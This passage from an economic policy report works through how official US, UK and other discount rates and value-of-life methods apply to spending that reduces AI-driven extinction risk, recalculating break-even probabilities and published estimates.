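The same calculation answers an objection to spending on AI safety. If AI makes everyone's descendants enormously rich, the Ramsey rule gives a very high discount rate, which appears to shrink future losses to almost nothing.

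Suppose AI raised growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, far above the 1.75% at the top of the British reviewers' plausible range. With pure time preference at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 0.5% + 1.25 × 10% = 13%. If the value of a life-year stayed constant, saving one life-year every year forever would be worth 7.7 life-years today, fewer than at any official rate. But if the value of a life-year rises in step with income, the effective rate is 1.13 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or 2.7%, close to the 3% that American agencies use now.

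Adding the percentages is slightly inaccurate when growth is this fast. Compounding them gives a discount rate of 13.2% and an effective rate of 2.9%. The table uses the compounded figures and assumes that the boom never ends.

| Income elasticity of the value of life | Effective rate | Discounted life-years | Break-even, catastrophe now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (value constant) | 13.2% | 7.6 | 1 in 13,000 |
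| 0.5 | 7.9% | 12.6 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1.0 | 2.9% | 34.2 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 1.25 | 0.5% | 200 | 1 in 340,000 |

The elasticity has the largest effect on the result here, though it changes the ordinary benchmark by less than a factor of two across the range of estimates. When the elasticity is more than slightly above 1.25, the effective rate is negative and the total has no limit.

A theoretical argument supports the high end of the elasticity range. The money value of a year of life is the welfare in that year divided by the welfare one more dollar would bring. If μ is 1.25, doubling someone's consumption divides the value of an extra dollar to them by 2.4. Unless the year itself has become less worth living, its money value must rise at least 2.4 times, so the elasticity must be at least 1.25. At 1.25, the rising value of life fully offsets the wealth effect and leaves only the 0.5% of pure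 time preference. Britain's health rate is based on this reasoning. An elasticity of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with any μ in the reviewers' range of 1 to 1.5, so either the estimates from workers' wages are too low or people's marginal value of money falls more slowly than the Ramsey calculation assumes.

Thirty years of 10% annual growth would multiply consumption by 17, and an elasticity of 1 would raise the value of a life-year from $500,000 to $8.7 million. Nobody has evidence from growth this fast, and elasticities estimated from much smaller differences in income may not apply to so large an increase.

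A permanent boom is also implausible. If growth is 10% for thirty years and 1.5% afterwards, with an elasticity of 1, there are 68 discounted life-years and the threshold is 1 in 116,000. Without the boom, the same inputs give 114 discounted life-years, so the boom cuts the value of survival by about 40%. The cut would be 80% if the value of a life-year stayed constant.

These figures leave out any premium for risk and assume that the gains reach ordinary people, which might not happen. HHS ties the value of life to workers' earnings, so if AI raised output mainly by replacing workers, the HHS method could leave the value of life flat, or even lower it, while average consumption rose sharply. An analyst who then based the discount rate on average consumption would get the 13% rate with no offsetting rise in the value of life. That would be an error, because the discount rate and the value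 of life must both reflect the same growth in the same people's income.

The opposite mistake would be to let the value of life grow at 10% and keep an official discount rate of 3%. The effective rate would be −6.4%, and a life-year fifty years from now would count as much as 27 today. Freeman and Groom found a smaller mismatch of this kind in Britain, where some departments assume a growth rate for benefits that differs from the 2% growth assumed in the old discount rate. They recommend reviewing the rate early if growth forecasts change substantially, and a forecast of 10% would certainly be a substantial change.

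## When the discount rate already contains the risk of catastrophe

Until October 2026, Britain's 3.5% discount rate included 1 percentage point for the risk of catastrophe. An analyst who used that rate to value a measure against extinction counted the risk twice, once as the harm to prevent and once as a reason to discount the benefit of preventing it.

### What HM Treasury put in the term

In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury describes the catastrophe term, L, as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals do not normally include, such as a natural disaster with no direct connection to the project. L also includes a small premium for systemic risk, because the costs and benefits of public projects usually rise and fall with national income. HM Treasury puts the total at 1% and calls that figure "the probability of catastrophic risk".

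Freeman and Groom concluded in their review that the 1% term mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. Existential risk is the chance that humanity loses its future altogether. Individual mortality is the chance that a particular person dies before receiving a benefit, and obsolescence is the chance that a project stops being useful, for example because a new technology replaces it. About 1% of British people die every year, so mortality alone could account for the whole term.

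HM Treasury probably did not mean that there is a 1% chance of human extinction each year. It tells analysts that British rates may not suit overseas aid projects, partly because catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries. That is true of risks such as war and earthquakes, but the chance of human extinction is the same for every country.

### How a safety measure can change its own discount rate

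Suppose, however, that an analyst takes the 1% literally, as a yearly chance that the future is lost. The discount rate for a measure against extinction then becomes circular:

1. A benefit due in year t arrives only if no catastrophe happens first. At 1% a year, the chance of that is 0.99^t, and L builds this chance into the discount factor.
2. Extinction would destroy every later benefit, so the yearly chance of extinction is part of L.
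3. A measure against extinction lowers that chance.
4. The measure therefore lowers the discount rate, and the analyst needs the rate to value the measure.

The conclusion follows if the first two premises are true. The analyst can still get an answer by calculating the value of the future with and without the measure and taking the difference.

Read literally, a 1% yearly chance of loss means a 63% chance within a century, since 0.99^100 is 0.37, and few people would accept that figure. HM Treasury's declining schedule lowers the health rate, which consists only of pure time preference and L, in proportion to the standard rate. If L shrinks in the same proportion, it falls to 0.86% after year 30 and 0.71% after year 75, which reduces the chance of loss within a century to 58%. The Stern Review of climate economics, which the British government published in 2006, used a yearly extinction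 risk of 0.1%, or about 10% per century.

### A danger that passes and a danger that lasts

The effect of L depends on how long the measure works. A constant 3.5% discount rate with no end date keeps the arithmetic simple and gives 28.6 discounted life-years.

Some dangers arise only once, such as the release of a particular AI system that might escape control. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction from that release by Δp saves Δp × 28.6 life-years per person. It does not change the discount rate, because the dangers of later years stay the same. In the benchmark case, the $100 billion measure breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 49,000. Under the literal reading, L should stay in the rate here because people who survive this year's danger still face next year's, so their future is worth less than if they were safe forever.

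A lasting cut in L lowers the discount rate itself. If a treaty halved L permanently, the rate would fall from 3.5% to 3% and each person's discounted life-years would rise from 28.6 to 33.3. At $500,000 per life-year, that gain of 4.8 life-years is worth $2.4 million per person, or about $810 trillion across 340 million people, which is roughly 27 years of American output. Removing L altogether would lower the rate to 2.5% and raise the total to 40 life-years, a gain of 11.4.

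An analyst who ignored the circularity and kept the rate at 3.5% would value a lasting cut in L as a series of one-off cuts, one each year. That method gives 4.1 life-years instead of 4.8 for halving L, and 8.2 instead of 11.4 for removing it. The error is large only if the measure removes much of the risk. A single payment of $100 billion breaks even if it permanently lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 1.4 million, which changes the discount rate from 3.5% to 3.49993%. The circularity barely affects the answer for any measure near its break-even point.

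How long the effect lasts matters much more. If the $100 billion lowers the risk for only ten years, the required cut is about 1 in 400,000 in each of those years. If the program costs $100 billion every year, the required yearly cut is again 1 in 49,000, because the costs recur along with the benefits.

L matters most when the rest of the rate is small. Under the guidance before October 2026, a department could discount lives at the health rate of 1.5%, two-thirds of which is L.

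| Catastrophe term | Standard rate | Discounted life-years | Break-even, one-off cut | Health rate | Discounted life-years | Break-even, one-off cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 28.6 | 1 in 49,000 | 1.5% | 66.7 | 1 in 113,000 |
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 33.3 | 1 in 57,000 | 1.0% | 100 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 0 | 2.5% | 40 | 1 in 68,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 1 in 340,000 |

Removing the catastrophe-risk term makes survival worth 40% more at the standard rate and three times as much at the health rate. HM Treasury's limit of 125 years would reduce the factor of three to about 1.6, because much of the extra value lies in later centuries.

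### Whether the rate counts the same danger twice

HM Treasury defines L as covering risks that appraisals normally leave out and that have no direct connection to the project, so L should exclude the danger that a measure targets. An appraisal of an AI safety program deals with the risk from AI explicitly, so under this definition L covers only other hazards, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Those hazards belong in the calculation because people whom the program saves from AI could still die from them.

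However, the number does not match the definition, because HM Treasury uses 1% for every project, whichever risks the appraisal already covers. If AI accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the 1%, removing it would lower the rate to 3.4% and move the threshold only from 1 in 49,000 to 1 in 50,000. Even if AI accounted for the whole 1%, the threshold would be 1 in 68,000. At the standard rate, double counting can therefore make survival look at most about 30% less valuable than it is.

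Discounting for ordinary deaths is a clearer mistake. The benchmark's population is constant, so these deaths do not reduce the life-years that extinction would destroy. Discounting for them treats the population as if it were slowly shrinking.

Obsolescence does not belong in the rate either. A safety technique designed for today's AI systems could become useless when developers change their methods. That is a good reason to expect a smaller or shorter cut in risk, but it does not make the lives the technique saves any less valuable. Freeman and Groom likewise recommend that analysts of any project put obsolescence into the expected benefits and leave individual mortality out of the discount rate.

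If the catastrophe term covers only extinction hazards other than AI, and the Stern Review's 0.1% is about right for them, the discount rate is 2.6%. That gives 38.5 discounted life-years and a break-even probability of 1 in 65,000. On the same assumption, the health discount rate is 0.6%, which gives 167 discounted life-years and a break-even probability of 1 in 283,000.

The forecast can also cause double counting. Suppose experts estimate a 2% chance that AI kills everyone in 20 years' time. If this is the chance as seen from today, it already allows for the possibility that something else destroys the world first. Applying L to those 20 years multiplies the benefit by 0.99^20, or 0.82, which counts that possibility twice. If the experts mean a 2% chance given that the world survives until then, the reduction is correct. An analyst has to know which probability the experts gave, because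 applying L lowers the benefit by 18%.

### A premium for project risk instead of a chance of catastrophe

Freeman and Groom reinterpret L as a premium for project risk, which removes the circularity. Preventing extinction has no obvious effect on how closely the benefits of an ordinary road or hospital follow the economy, so a measure to prevent it no longer changes its own discount rate.

Under the old reading, a possible catastrophe made the future less valuable because the future might not exist. The reviewers' 0.5-point cut for rare disasters makes the future more valuable, because people would value an extra pound more in a deep slump. The risk of extinction, however, is a reason to save less, because nobody would be left to benefit from the savings.

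The new formula therefore seems to make no explicit allowance for extinction. To include one, an analyst has to reduce the expected benefits for each later year by the chance that humanity has already died out. If the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, this lowers the total under the reviewers' standard schedule from 34.7 discounted life-years to 33.6, so leaving it out makes little difference.

### Lower rates for social insurance projects

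Freeman and Groom's exception for social insurance projects covers measures that reduce severe risks to society as a whole and bring the highest returns when the economy is declining sharply. Their examples are pandemic preparedness, defenses that protect people in wartime, and counter-terrorism measures against the largest attacks. They note that climate economists have long used the same reasoning to justify cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

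In the earlier example of a slump that cuts consumption by a third, an extra pound is worth 1.66 times as much as in a normal year. £100 of benefit from a medicine stockpile during such a slump is therefore worth £166 in normal-year money. The reviewers reflect this by replacing the 1% premium with one of −0.5%. Added to the 2% risk-free rate, this gives 1.5% for the first 30 years, falling to 1.0% for years 31 to 75 and 0.75% for years 76 to 125. This −0.5% premium is separate from the rare-disaster adjustment of the same size, which is already in the 2% and applies to every project. Subtracting 0.5 points again would give 1.0% for the first 30 years, a rate nobody has proposed.

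A lower discount rate only roughly reproduces the factor of 1.66. Compared with 3%, a 1.5% rate raises the value of a benefit by 1.5% if it arrives next year, 16% after ten years and 55% after thirty. But a slump raises the value of an extra pound by the same proportion whether it happens next year or an equally bad one happens in thirty years. The reviewers' rates therefore add the most value to protection against distant disasters.

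It is unconfirmed whether HM Treasury adopted these rates. By the University of York's count, ministers apparently rejected three of the review's recommendations, and these rates could be among them. Even under the reviewers' proposal, a department could use the lower rates only if it persuaded HM Treasury that its project was an exceptional case.

The social insurance rates give 64 discounted life-years over 125 years. The next table applies these rates, the standard schedule and a version with no risk premium to the benchmark. In the last two columns, the value of a life-year grows by 1.5% a year.

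| Premium for risk | Rates for years 1–30, 31–75, 76–125 | Discounted life-years, constant value | Break-even, catastrophe now | Discounted life-years, value growing 1.5% | Break-even, catastrophe now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (standard projects) | 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% | 34.7 | 1 in 59,000 | 64.7 | 1 in 110,000 |
| None | 2%, 1.5%, 1.25% | 50.8 | 1 in 86,000 | 113 | 1 in 191,000 |
| −0.5% (social insurance) | 1.5%, 1.0%, 0.75% | 64.1 | 1 in 109,000 | 156 | 1 in 266,000 |

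If the value of life is constant, classifying a measure as social insurance nearly doubles the value of preventing an immediate catastrophe. For a catastrophe 20 years away, the classification multiplies the value by 2.4 and lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 80,000. For a £75 billion program, using British values for population and life-years, it lowers the break-even probability for an immediate catastrophe from 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 4,100.

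### Whether preventing extinction is social insurance

A program to reduce AI risk fits much of the reviewers' definition. It addresses a severe risk to all of society, and in most years it would bring no visible benefit, like a vaccine stockpile in a year without a pandemic. Many AI catastrophes would not cause extinction. If criminals used AI to design a pathogen or shut down power grids, the survivors would be poorer, and a program that limited the damage would help them when they needed it most. For that part of AI safety, the case is about as good as it is for counter-terrorism.

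The case for a lower rate is much weaker for extinction itself. It depends on benefits reaching people who are unusually poor, but preventing extinction adds life-years in a world that survives, where people are as rich as they would have been anyway. If AI has sped up growth, they may be much richer.

A supporter of the lower rate could reply that successful counter-terrorism also leaves no disaster behind, yet the reviewers include it. This reply is partly right. Preventing the one-third slump altogether is worth less per pound than sending help in the middle of it, because each pound of averted loss is worth less as people get closer to their normal income. With μ at 1.25, the average averted pound is worth 1.28 times a normal one, compared with 1.66 times for a pound sent mid-slump. The remaining bonus exists because people would have lived through the slump. Extinction would leave no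 survivors to be poor, and the money value of a life-year already measures the whole loss, so adding a bonus for poverty would count hardship that nobody would experience.

That argument does not justify the standard 1% premium either, since nothing suggests that survival becomes less valuable in a recession. The reviewers would let HM Treasury approve a project-specific premium, based on the project's beta, if the evidence for it is good enough. A beta of zero gives the threshold of 1 in 86,000 in the middle row of the table. Zero seems the most defensible choice for a measure aimed purely at extinction, although nobody has the evidence to estimate the beta of human survival.

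There is a practical argument for keeping the social insurance class narrow. From 1999 to 2014, Norway let analysts vary the discount rate with a project's risk. It stopped partly because government sectors applied the adjustments inconsistently. One respondent to the reviewers' survey predicted that risk-based rates in Britain would lead to "gaming" over how projects were classified. A department with an AI program would have an obvious reason to describe it as insurance, but so would departments whose projects had much weaker claims to that description.

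Analysts who use the social insurance rates should be careful about combining them with a rising value of life. Unlike the old health rate, which also started at 1.5%, the social insurance rate still includes the wealth effect, so an analyst could seemingly add growth in the value of life. The discount then disappears for the first 30 years, because 1.5% growth cancels a 1.5% rate. After that, each life-year counts for more than the one before, and by year 125 a life-year is worth 1.8 present ones. The total is about 156 discounted life-years at year 125 and 339 at year 200, and it rises without limit as the time horizon lengthens.

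The reviewers set pure time preference at 0.5%, so an analyst should be suspicious of a result in which later lives count for more than present ones. The two adjustments conflict because the lower rate is for benefits that reach people during a disaster, when they are poor, while the 1.5% growth in the value of life assumes that people keep getting richer. The benefit of preventing extinction arrives in the richer future, so the calculation should include the growth but not the lower rate. Without a risk premium, that gives 113 discounted life-years over 125 years, or a break-even probability of 1 in 191,000.

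## What official guidance says about distant, irreversible and society-wide harm

OMB and HM Treasury both warn analysts not to rely on the standard rates alone when a decision affects later generations. HM Treasury requires an extra calculation in such cases, while the OMB text now in force only suggests one. Neither gives any instructions about people who would never be born, although they account for much of the loss from extinction.

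### Lower rates for later generations

In the 2003 Circular A-4, OMB wrote that people prefer to have things sooner in their own lives, but that society may be wrong to apply the same preference to later generations, who cannot take part in the decision. OMB also argued, however, that if later generations are richer, discounting their benefits less amounts to a transfer from poorer people to richer ones. In its view, even an analyst who refuses to discount later people's welfare should therefore discount future costs and benefits measured in money. For that case, OMB cited estimates from the 1990s that put the discount rate at 1% to 3% a year.

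An agency whose rule has important effects across generations "might consider" a further test at a "lower but positive" rate, in addition to 3% and 7%. This further test is optional. At 1%, one place in the population is worth 100 discounted life-years, and the benchmark measure breaks even at 1 in 170,000. The word "positive" rules out a rate of zero, which would make the total infinite, but allows 0.1%, which would give a threshold of 1 in 1.7 million.

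In 2023 OMB went further by adopting the declining schedule of discount rates and telling agencies to show undiscounted effects for each year. The 2025 reversal revoked both changes and restored the optional test.

The British test is stricter. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) applied to proposals that had effects more than fifty years away and caused very large, practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. Analysts had to discount at the standard rates, repeat the calculation without pure time preference, and explain the difference. HM Treasury based this requirement on the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference is ethically indefensible when costs and benefits involve large, irreversible transfers from the future to the present. By February 2026 it had simplified the trigger to any appraisal that runs beyond fifty years.

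The reduced rates are 3.0% for the first 30 years, 2.57% for years 31 to 75 and 2.14% for years 76 to 125. They give 34.5 discounted life-years, compared with 29.8 at the standard rates, and lower the benchmark threshold from 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 59,000. For a catastrophe 20 years away, the threshold falls from 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 33,000. The effect is small because the test removes only half a percentage point and leaves the wealth effect and the catastrophe term in the rate.

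The test fits extinction badly in other ways:

- HM Treasury published reduced rates only for the standard schedule. An analyst who applied them to lives, which the February guidance discounted at 1.5%, would raise the rate to 3%, so a test designed to give later generations more weight would give them less. Taking pure time preference out of the health rate instead would give 1% for the first 30 years. If the rate then fell in the same proportion as the others, there would be 74.7 discounted life-years and a threshold of 1 in 127,000.
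- HM Treasury treats the gap between the two results as an estimate of the wealth transfer that pure time preference causes. In the benchmark the gap is about $800 trillion, but extinction does not transfer wealth to anyone.
- The reduced rates continue past year 300, as the Department for Transport's summary in *Forthcoming change* also shows, although HM Treasury stops present values at year 125. The years after 125 would add 3.0 discounted life-years.

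Germany has a test like the British one, but with a much larger effect. In *Methodenkonvention 3.1* (2020), the German Environment Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at €195 with pure time preference at 1%, and at €680 with none. The agency recommends using €680 as a sensitivity test. The effect is larger than for the benchmark because most climate damage comes late, and because the German test lowers pure time preference by a full percentage point.

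In the years before a 2015 reform, the Dutch government discounted most effects at 5.5% but irreversible environmental damage at 4%. Applying the lower rate to the benchmark would move the threshold from 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 43,000. Irreversibility is a questionable reason for a lower rate, though, because a permanent loss already counts for more than a temporary one when analysts add up the years of damage.

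### Undiscounted figures instead of a second rate

Freeman and Groom would replace the British test with undiscounted figures for each year. If the benchmark measure cut the risk by 1 in 57,000, the break-even level at a 3% discount rate, these figures would show a cost of $100 billion now and an expected benefit of $3 billion in every later year. The undiscounted benefits would cover the cost after about 33 years. If people alive today live 40 more years, they would receive $120 billion of benefit for their $100 billion, so the measure would not require them to sacrifice for later generations.

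A profile of undiscounted benefits over time is easier to interpret than a second present value, but it cannot replace a decision rule. The benefits reach $375 billion by year 125 and keep growing, so a minister still has to decide how many years to count.

The reviewers' standard schedule and the test both give a threshold of 1 in 59,000, so the benchmark would stay about the same if the government adopted the schedule in full and dropped the test. But a minister would no longer see the effect of removing pure time preference. Subtracting it from the reviewers' new rates would give 41.5 discounted life-years and a threshold of 1 in 70,000.

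It is unconfirmed whether the old test survived the 2026 reform. HM Treasury updated its discounting guidance on 28 October, but its notice did not describe the changes, EconoTimes reported.

### Why values from small risks do not scale up

In the 2003 Circular, OMB told agencies to make clear that the value of a statistical life applies to small risks of death, not to very large reductions in one person's risk.

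A simple model shows where the multiplication fails. Suppose a person consumes $60,000 a year, about the American average, and values a year of life at $500,000, or 8.3 times as much. Suppose also that the value of extra money falls as consumption rises, at the rate the British reviewers assume (μ = 1.25). These assumptions determine what share of consumption the person would permanently give up to avoid an immediate risk of death.

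| Risk of death removed | Share of consumption, by simple multiplication | Share the person would actually give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.083% | 0.083% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 83% | 53% |
| 20% | 167% | 75% |
| 100% | 833% | 99% |

Simple multiplication works for small risks, but at a risk of 20% it implies that a person would pay more than they have. Each payment makes the next dollar harder to give up, so the value of a risk reduction grows more slowly than its size.

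The benchmark threshold of 1 in 57,000 is well within the range where multiplication works, so the non-marginal size of extinction does not undermine it for the people who would be killed. But the standard formula overstates the value of a very effective program. In this model, removing a 10% chance of extinction is worth about a third less to the people at risk than the formula implies.

### Welfare analysis without a standard rate

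Freeman and Groom want a welfare analysis, which has no standard discount rate, for effects beyond 125 years and for the largest projects. The analyst estimates how many people will be alive and how well off they will be, with and without the project, and adds up their welfare instead of discounting money.

The benchmark measure might not qualify by size, since it costs about 0.3% of a year's American output and its expected benefit at the break-even point is equally small. But almost any measure against extinction would qualify by time horizon, because it would protect lives long past year 125.

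The model in the last table can be extended to later generations, with consumption growing at 1.5% a year and pure time preference at 0.5%. The steps are:

1. Find the consumption at which a year of life would be no better than no life at all. With a life-year worth $500,000 today, the model puts it at about $660 a year.
2. Calculate the welfare of a life-year at each later level of consumption. With μ at 1.25, welfare rises with income but never exceeds 1.48 times today's level.
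3. Reduce each year's welfare by pure time preference alone and add up the years.

The total is worth 241 present life-years per person, and the threshold is 1 in 410,000. The calculation no longer involves future money, so the wealth effect does not apply.

The result depends on assumptions that officials would find hard to defend as settled facts. If pure time preference is zero, the sum is infinite unless the analyst includes some chance that humanity dies out from another cause. If that chance is 0.1% a year, as in the Stern Review, the threshold is about 1 in 2.3 million. Moving from a standard rate to welfare analysis can therefore matter far more than any dispute over the rate. As a fallback, if HM Treasury decides to keep discount rates for transformational projects, the reviewers see no convincing case for departing from the values they recommend elsewhere, which would leave the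 threshold at 1 in 59,000.

### Several catastrophes at once

Break-even analysis evaluates one measure at a time. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can mislead when society faces several large dangers, because averting all of them may be a mistake even when averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

In their model, a catastrophe destroys part of everyone's consumption, and society can avert it by giving up a permanent share of consumption. Let w be the largest share worth paying to avert one catastrophe alone, and τ the share it would actually cost. With η measuring how fast extra money loses value (the role of μ in the Ramsey rule), they define

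B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

When η is above 1, society should prevent the set of catastrophes that maximizes (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s, where B is the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and K is the cost.

Suppose society would give up 30% of its consumption to avert any one of three dangers, averting each costs 25%, and η is 2. Doing nothing scores 1. Averting one danger scores 1.07, averting two scores 1.04, and averting all three scores 0.96, which is worse than doing nothing. The best policy is to avert only one, because paying for it makes society poorer, and giving up another 25% is then harder to bear.

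This interaction is negligible at the scale of the benchmark. If averting each of the three dangers were worth 1.2% of consumption and cost 1%, society should avert all of them. The interaction would matter if governments considered, say, a long halt to AI development alongside very expensive programs against pandemics and climate change.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Martin and Pindyck added deaths to the model and estimated that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. Extinction risks interact in another way, because removing one makes the future safer and so raises the value of removing the next. In the earlier example with a 3.5% rate, removing the first half of the catastrophe term adds 4.8 discounted life-years, and removing the second half adds another 6.7. An analyst who evaluated two such programs separately would undervalue the pair.

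### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Freeman and Groom say that real options approaches handle irreversible outcomes, "such as extinction or lock-in," better than standard discounting does. They are discussing environmental scarcity and natural capital, so "extinction" evidently means the loss of species, not human extinction.

Real options analysis may still be useful because it puts a value on keeping a choice open while more information arrives. Suppose a new AI system would bring $10 trillion of benefits if released now, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. At the benchmark's 3%, the expected loss is $5.7 trillion. Release therefore has a net benefit of $4.3 trillion and would pass a standard appraisal that compared it only with never releasing the system.

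Suppose the developer could wait a year and test the system. Waiting is worth $9.7 trillion today if the test is certain to reveal the danger, $7.0 trillion if it has a 50% chance of doing so, and $4.2 trillion, slightly less than immediate release, if it would reveal nothing. Waiting breaks even with immediate release if the test has about a 2% chance of revealing the danger. This assumes that nobody else releases a similar system in the meantime. If a competitor would, the case for waiting largely disappears.

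OMB included real options in the 2003 Circular, mostly with regulation in mind. If waiting would reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, OMB told agencies to count the lost chance to wait as a cost of acting now, and to carefully analyze any harm that the delay allows. A company could cite the first part against an early AI safety rule, because it could not recover its compliance costs. The argument is weak if the harm is extinction, which is permanent, because a government can repeal a bad rule.

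### Foreigners and people who would never be born

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would harm people in every country. In the 2003 Circular, OMB told agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision let agencies use a global estimate as their main one in some cases, including when regulating a cross-border harm based on its global effects might encourage other governments to do the same.

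Several commenters supported this, including the Legal Priorities Project, a research group concerned with protecting future generations through law. Others said it was speculative to assume that foreign governments would reciprocate, or argued that those governments had an incentive to free-ride. Some wanted every analysis to include a global estimate, but not as the main estimate. OMB rejected a uniform rule and told agencies to assess in each case whether reciprocity or free-riding was likely.

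Valuing life-years worldwide at the same $500,000 lowers the break-even probability at a 3% discount rate to 1 in 1.4 million. Scaling each country's value to its income instead gives about 1 in 220,000, because world output is roughly four times American output. This choice affects the result more than any change in official discount rates since 2003.

Officials have not addressed whether to count people who would never be born. When OMB and HM Treasury discuss later generations, they consider people who will be better or worse off depending on today's decision, not people who will exist only if the decision goes one way. This omission is not a refusal to count them. HM Treasury excludes everything after year 125 from a standard present value, whoever it affects, but for earlier years it has not told analysts to leave out people who would never be born.

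One argument for counting unborn people by default is that analysts already count the people a flood wall will protect in 2100, most of whom are not yet born. However, the wall does not determine whether those people exist. Officials also do not normally count new lives as benefits. If a childcare subsidy led to 10,000 additional births, those lives would be worth about $150 billion at the benchmark's values, but an appraisal would not usually credit the subsidy with that sum. An analyst who counts new lives only when the subject is extinction therefore needs to explain why. One possible explanation is that a society with more or fewer children still has a future, while extinction ends everything that people have built and hoped to pass on. That is a moral argument, which neither the discount rate nor the value of a life-year reflects.

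The table shows how much this affects the benchmark. "People killed" means everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, with an average of 40 years left to live. If the catastrophe is 20 years away, that includes people born in the meantime. The earlier calculation, which covered only people alive now, left them out.

| Method | Catastrophe now, everyone counted | Catastrophe now, only people killed | In 20 years, everyone counted | In 20 years, only people killed |
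|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 5,900 |
| US, 3% | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| US, optional test at 1% | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 139,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| UK, standard rates until October 2026 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| UK, test without pure time preference | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
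| Welfare analysis, 0.5% pure time preference | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 377,000 | 1 in 59,000 |

Leaving out people who would never be born hardly changes the required cut in risk at a 7% discount rate. The required cut rises by about 40% at 3%, triples at 1%, and is more than six times as large under welfare analysis. Official guidance does not address these people. That omission matters little at the standard rates, but it is a serious gap when analysts use the lower rates and special methods that officials suggest for harm to later generations.

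## Published estimates for AI catastrophe, recalculated at official rates

Published estimates of how much it is worth paying to prevent an AI catastrophe come from academics, who chose their own discount rates. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, stay closest to official practice. They aim to show that ordinary American cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending, without relying on the enormous number of people who might live in the distant future. They argue that a government that gave those people full weight would have to impose extreme sacrifices on present voters and would lose their support.

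### A $400 billion program and a ten-year wait

Their program combines vaccine research, pathogen detection, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The program therefore lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
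2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays all the costs now and gets the benefit only after ten years, a 7% rate reduces $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

The program's benefits exceed its costs by about 60%, and it would break even if it cut the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, mostly from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, so the program has to remove about 3% of that risk to break even.

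The discount rate enters only in the fourth step. Because the calculation values each life as a single sum and leaves out later generations, discounting applies only to the ten-year wait. Ten years falls within the first band of every official schedule, so the lower rates for distant years have no effect.

| Discount rate | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut, $7 million per life | Break-even cut, $11.8 million per life |
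|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (US, higher rate) | $646 billion | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 3.5% (UK until October 2026) | $901 billion | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 3% (US, lower rate; new UK rate) | $945 billion | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2% (US, 2023 schedule) | $1,042 billion | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 1.5% (proposed UK rate for social insurance) | $1,095 billion | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 4,600 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 3% raises the benefit by 46%. The increase would be 4% if the catastrophe were one year away, and the benefit would triple if it were thirty years away. If the government instead spread the $400 billion evenly over the decade and the protection arrived at the same pace, benefits would be 3.2 times costs at any discount rate.

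Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk than 0.1. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, they estimate that the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut multiplies the benefit-cost ratio by 5, the higher value of life by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5, which together raise it from 1.6 to about 20.

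About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans alive in 2025, and the rest to people born before the catastrophe. Without the second group, the benefit at a 7% discount rate falls to $517 billion, which still covers the cost. In Britain, with the same cost per person, about £2.1 million per life and the new 3% rate, the benefit would be only 94% of the cost.

In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley test a much lower value of $100,000 per life-year and get a benefit of $412 billion, just above the cost. They discount life-years only for the ten-year wait, whereas official practice also discounts each year of a person's remaining life. If everyone has 43 years left, as their total implies, the benefit falls to about $340 billion at 3% and $130 billion at 7%. At either rate, the program would then fail a cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points but pass if it cut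 the risk by 0.5 points. This is the only version of their argument in which the discount rate could change the result, though $100,000 is far below the $611,000 that HHS uses at a 3% rate.

The program is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list. At $7 million per life, this spending breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 at a 7% discount rate, or by 1 in 95,000 at 3%. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade if it is constant. At 7%, the AI spending would then have to remove only 0.15% of one decade's risk to break even.

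### What American guidance would have added

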